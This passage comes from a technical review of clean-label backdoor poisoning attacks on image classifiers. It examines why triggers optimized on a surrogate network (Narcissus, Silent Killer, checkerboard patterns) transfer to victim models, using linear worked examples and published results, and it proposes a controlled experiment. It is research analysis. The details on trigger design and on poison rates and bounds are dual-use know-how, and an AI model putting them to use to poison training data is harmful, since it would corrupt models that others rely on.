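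- *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers another account of what networks share. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and a perturbation can exploit the overlap. Correlations in the data influence how the features are arranged. Between networks trained from different random seeds, attacks transferred 98% of the time when all the features were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

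The near-zero similarity between ordinary classifiers is a problem for the shared-features explanation, because most backdoor victims are ordinary classifiers. However, the study that measured this similarity computed a separate perturbation for each image. A single trigger optimized over many images can't rely on the peculiarities of any one image, so it may depend more on features that networks share.

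### A linear example of the head start

Take an image with three pixel values, each of which the attacker can change by at most 1 unit. The surrogate's "bird" score has weights (3, −2, 1), and the victim's has weights (2, −1, −1). The best pattern for the surrogate follows the signs of its weights, *d* = (1, −1, 1), and raises the surrogate's score by 6. On the victim, the same pattern gains

$$2\cdot 1+(-1)(-1)+(-1)\cdot 1=2.$$

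The best pattern for the victim, (1, −1, −1), would gain 4, so the surrogate's pattern achieves half of the maximum before any poisoning. A random pattern of +1s and −1s would gain nothing on average.

The pattern achieves half of the maximum because only some of the victim's weights match the surrogate's in sign. The absolute values of the victim's weights add up to 4, and the two weights with matching signs account for 3 of that. If the matching share is *a*, the pattern achieves 2*a* − 1 of the maximum, which is 2(0.75) − 1 = 0.5 here.

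With more pixels, even slight agreement between the surrogate and the victim helps. Suppose a victim has 3,072 weights of size 0.05 and the bound is 16/255, as in the earlier linear example for Narcissus. The largest possible gain is about 9.6. A trigger optimized on a surrogate that agrees with the victim on only 55% of the signs still gains 0.96, while a random pattern typically gains or loses about 0.17.

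### What training on the poisons adds

Each training step on a poisoned bird adds a small multiple of the pattern to the victim's weights. It also adds a multiple of the bird image, which this example ignores. If the multiples of the pattern add up to *k*, the victim's weights become (2 + *k*, −1 − *k*, −1 + *k*), and the pattern now gains

$$(2+k)+(1+k)+(-1+k)=2+3k.$$

The gain reaches 4 when *k* = 2/3, which makes up the half that the surrogate missed. Once *k* exceeds 1, the victim's third weight turns positive, and the surrogate's pattern becomes the best pattern for the victim too. The pattern (1, 1, 1) gains nothing on the original victim. Its gain also grows by 3*k*, but it takes twice as much training (*k* = 4/3) to reach 4.

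The model learns a pattern more slowly if the pattern already raises the score for the correct class. The poisons are correctly labeled, so a higher score means a smaller prediction error and smaller weight updates. A bird image with a score of 2 has a prediction error of about 0.12. If the pattern already adds 2 to that score, the error drops to about 0.018, and each training step adds less than a sixth as much of the pattern to the weights. In this linear model, a pattern that starts with a higher score stays ahead of one that doesn't, but its lead shrinks during training.

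Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a related model exactly, though with wrong labels. A single neuron separates two classes using a linear term and the square of one feature. The attacker adds a pattern of strength α to a fraction π of one class and relabels those examples. Before any poisoning, the pattern's success rate is

$$\Phi(-S+\alpha T a),$$

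where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *S* measures how well separated the classes are, *T* is the size of a unit-strength pattern relative to natural variation, and *a* is its alignment with the direction from the source class to the target class. With *S* = 1.5 and α*T* = 2, the rate is 6.7% when *a* = 0 and 31% when *a* = 0.5. A strong, well-aligned pattern can succeed almost every time on a clean model, which Seddik and Seddik do not count as a backdoor.

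When *a* = 0, the poisons create the response. The squared term has no weight in the clean model and gains weight as π increases. If the neuron's feature adapts to the pattern, the pattern strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/4), compared with π^(−1/2) for a purely linear model. With a hundredth as many poisons, an attacker would need a pattern about 3 times as strong if the feature adapts and 10 times as strong if the model is linear. This supports the idea that a victim model can learn its own trigger detector, although the theory covers only one neuron and assumes the best possible feature direction.

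The required strength is also inversely proportional to *T*. For a pattern *v* and data covariance Σ,

$$T^2=v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v,$$

which is the quantity that Yang and colleagues set out to maximize when they derived the checkerboard. Seddik and Seddik describe *T* as large in directions where the data vary a lot, but their formula implies the reverse. Patterns along directions in which natural images vary little are therefore easier to learn in this model, with no surrogate involved.

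*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) makes a similar assumption for attacks that change labels but not images. It requires images with and without the trigger to be easy to tell apart, so that a model can learn the backdoor from very few poisoned examples.

### What makes one surrogate better than another

GoogLeNet was both the most accurate surrogate for Narcissus and the most effective, though not the largest, since ResNet-18 has more neurons.

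The surrogate's robustness may affect transfer as well as its accuracy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations transfer better when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed that these networks relied more on whole objects, while ordinary networks focused on local details. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argued that robust and fragile features are entangled, and used this to make adversarial examples that transfer well even when the attacker wants a specific wrong class. But *RobustBlack* (2024), in its review of earlier explanations, cites a finding that simpler, shallower networks tend to produce more transferable examples.

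"Better" could mean more accurate, more robust or simpler. These qualities can conflict, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The explanation is hard to test unless someone chooses in advance which quality "better" refers to.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the simplest prediction of each explanation when it is the only one at work:

| Explanation | Surrogate that never saw the victim's data | Transfer in opposite directions | Pattern made without a surrogate | Transformer as victim |
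|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior of the class | Works if the attacker has target-class images | Similar both ways | Works only if it happens to resemble the class | As easy to attack as other networks |
| Shared fragile features | Works if the two datasets have such features in common | Can differ | Has little effect | Harder to attack if it uses other features |
| Learning from the poisons | Works if the pattern is easy to learn | Depends on the pattern and the victim | Can work just as well | Fixed and optimized triggers weaken together |
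| Better surrogate | Works less well if the surrogate's features suit the task less | The better network makes the stronger trigger | No prediction | Depends mostly on the surrogate |

### Surrogates trained on other data

Narcissus succeeded 85.88% of the time with a surrogate trained only on Tiny-ImageNet. This result fits all four explanations, since the attacker still computed the trigger on bird images, both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things, and the victim trained on the poisoned images. Fine-tuning the surrogate briefly on birds improved the attack, which is expected if a surrogate better suited to the task produces a better trigger, but longer fine-tuning undid the gain.

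Triggers that Yu and colleagues made for CIFAR-10 did not work on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets contain very similar images. A pattern that is easy to learn on one should be easy to learn on the other, and the checkerboard trigger did work on both. Ease of learning is therefore unlikely to fully explain why Yu and colleagues' trigger, whose adversarial part depends on the classes the surrogate knows, carries over to new architectures.

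The traffic-sign tests by Arazzi and Nocera also support this explanation, but less conclusively. Their triggers worked less well against convolutional victims on traffic signs than on CIFAR-100. That is consistent with the shared-features explanation, but traffic-sign models may also be harder to backdoor. When Nguyen and colleagues put a fixed patch on a randomly chosen 10% of the target class's traffic-sign images, the attack succeeded only 5.80% of the time.

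*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) separates the effects of data and architecture more directly, though it doesn't involve poisoning. It compared pairs of detectors that shared a main architecture, pretraining or training data. Sharing an architecture mattered more for transfer with one method of computing the perturbations, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more with another. Which similarities between networks matter may therefore depend on how the attacker computes the perturbation, so a result for one optimized trigger may not apply to another.

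### Asymmetric transfer

Silent Killer's triggers succeeded 90.92% of the time when transferred from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 but 32.44% in the opposite direction. This asymmetry does not by itself rule out shared features as the explanation, even though two networks are equally similar whichever one is the surrogate. The linear example is asymmetric too. If the original victim becomes the surrogate, its pattern (1, −1, −1) gains 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 on the other model, out of a possible 6. Transfer is therefore 67% of the maximum in this direction and 50% in the original one, although the cosine between the weights is 0.76 in both cases.

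A gap of 58 points conflicts with the idea that the data alone fix the direction of the trigger. However, Lederer and colleagues optimized their pattern to push source-class images into the target class, so their result does not directly test the claim about Narcissus. Narcissus also transfers asymmetrically, succeeding 99.97% of the time from ResNet-18 to EfficientNet-B0 and 82.05% in reverse. This gap might be smaller because of the trigger's inward direction or because of amplification, which pushes many of the results close to 100%. In a linear model, the two ways of optimizing give the same pattern, so any difference between them would have to come from the nonlinear parts of a network.

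Surrogate quality could explain some of the Silent Killer results. MobileNetV2 was the least accurate of the three networks, and its triggers were the least effective on the other two, with an average success rate of 55%. However, VGG11 was about 2 points more accurate than ResNet-18, and triggers from both averaged 86%. MobileNetV2's trigger also worked very well on another MobileNetV2, so it was not weak in general.

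MobileNetV2 may be easy to attack because it learns triggers readily. But a victim's learning ability cannot explain why the attack success rate on the same ResNet-18 architecture was 76.97% with triggers optimized on VGG11 and 32.44% with triggers optimized on MobileNetV2. Either the VGG11 triggers were easier for ResNet-18 to learn, or they affected it more even without any poisoning. Testing both sets of triggers on clean ResNet-18 models would help distinguish these explanations.

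### Triggers that do not point toward the target class

The checkerboard is the strongest evidence that victim models learn a trigger from the poisoned examples. It is made without a surrogate or target-class data and has very little effect on clean models, yet it succeeds on several architectures. A trigger can therefore work on many networks without pointing into the target class or exploiting a fragile feature the networks share. Optimized triggers may work differently, because an attacker can optimize a pattern that is both easy to learn and already effective before poisoning.

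Random patterns can work if they are strong enough. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the whole-image pattern reached 99% at 32/255, and random noise limited to 200 pixel values, with no stated limit on the size of each change, reached 59%. Optimization may add little to such strong patterns, so tests at loose bounds cannot reveal much about why an optimized trigger transfers.

Ease of learning is not sufficient either. The shortcut pattern of Yu and colleagues was the easiest of their triggers for a small classifier to detect, but it succeeded only 30% of the time at 16/255. A universal adversarial perturbation was harder to detect and reached 51%. In experiments by Lederer and colleagues, optimizing a patch without changing its size added 46 points on average. The experiment does not show whether the optimized patch was easier to learn, had a head start, or both.

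The combined trigger of Yu and colleagues also conflicts with the idea that a trigger must point into the target class. It makes birds harder for a clean model to recognize, yet its 93% success rate was the highest among the triggers they limited to 16/255. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* goes further and argues that attacks work better when the trigger lowers a clean model's confidence in the target class, although its measurements only partly support this.

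The two approaches may have something in common, since both can help the trigger outweigh the features of a truck at test time. Yu and colleagues compute the adversarial part separately for each image, to hide that image's own class. Hiding the bird in a poisoned training image leaves more for the victim model to learn from the shortcut, and hiding the truck in a test image reduces the evidence against "bird". Narcissus instead adds evidence for "bird", using the same pattern on every image. Only Narcissus therefore needs a direction specific to the target class.

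### Transformers

Convolutional networks and transformers may rely on different parts of an image even when they assign it the same class. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) gives the example of an image of a snake, where ResNet-18 focused on the belly while Swin, a transformer, focused on the head and tail. The paper suggests that perturbations transfer better when they cover the regions that every model relies on. If so, differences in attention should affect transfer less for a trigger that covers the whole image than for a small patch.

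Lower success on a transformer would fit the shared-features explanation, but it could also mean that the transformer is slower to learn any trigger, as ViT-Small apparently was with the checkerboard. Results for optimized triggers are mixed. COMBAT did well on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 but poorly on one trained on ten ImageNet classes. On traffic signs, Arazzi and Nocera found the transformer the easiest victim even though their surrogate was a ResNet-18, so transformers do not always resist triggers from convolutional surrogates. None of these tests can show whether a transformer responds less to the trigger before poisoning or learns less from the poisons. To find out, researchers would have to test the optimized trigger on a clean transformer and compare it with a fixed pattern on the same poisoned architecture.

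### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The experiment would independently vary the surrogate's training data, the surrogate's architecture, and how easily a victim model can learn the trigger. The training data could be the victim's own dataset, similar photographs from other classes, or unrelated images such as traffic signs. The experiment would train every surrogate architecture on every dataset to separate the effect of architecture from the effect of data.

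Learnability is the hardest factor to separate from the head start. One way to do it is to reverse the sign of each trigger, so that every pixel it brightened becomes darker by the same amount. The reversed pattern has the same size and the same contrast between neighboring pixels, so it should be about equally easy to learn, but its effect on a clean model should be roughly the opposite. In the linear example, the surrogate's pattern starts with a gain of 2 on the victim, and its reverse starts with a loss of 2. If both versions worked equally well after poisoning, the head start would matter little.

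A second comparison would use the trigger with the wrong class. Researchers would optimize a pattern for birds, then add it to correctly labeled airplanes, with "airplane" as the target. If the trigger works because it shifts images toward the bird class, it should do much worse here. If any easily learned pattern would work, it should do about as well, apart from differences in how easy the two classes are to attack. The difference between the average images of two classes would be a useful third pattern, because it depends on the data but not on any network.

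The experiment could vary learnability by including fixed patterns that have little effect on clean models but that victims learn at different rates. The eight patterns that Yang and colleagues compared would be a start, though they reported clean-model rates only for the checkerboard. To test surrogate quality, researchers could use surrogates of the same architecture at several stages of training, with and without adversarial training, and check whether accuracy or robustness predicts transfer.

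Every trigger would also need a test on clean models of each victim architecture, at the same strength. These controls would add little work, because researchers can test any number of triggers on the same clean model. Three surrogate datasets, three surrogate architectures, three versions of each trigger (original, reversed and wrong-class) and three victim architectures give 81 combinations, so five random seeds each would require training 405 poisoned models. The controls would require only 15 clean models, five for each victim architecture. The poison rate and perturbation bound would have to be low enough to keep most attack success rates well below 100%, because differences between triggers disappear near that limit.

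Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover different parts of this design. The deepfake study compares shared architecture with shared data, and the superposition work controls the correlations in the data, but neither trains a victim on poisoned data. Yang and colleagues include clean-model controls for the checkerboard and vary the pattern but not the surrogate. Seddik and Seddik separate alignment from learning in a theoretical analysis of a single-neuron victim.
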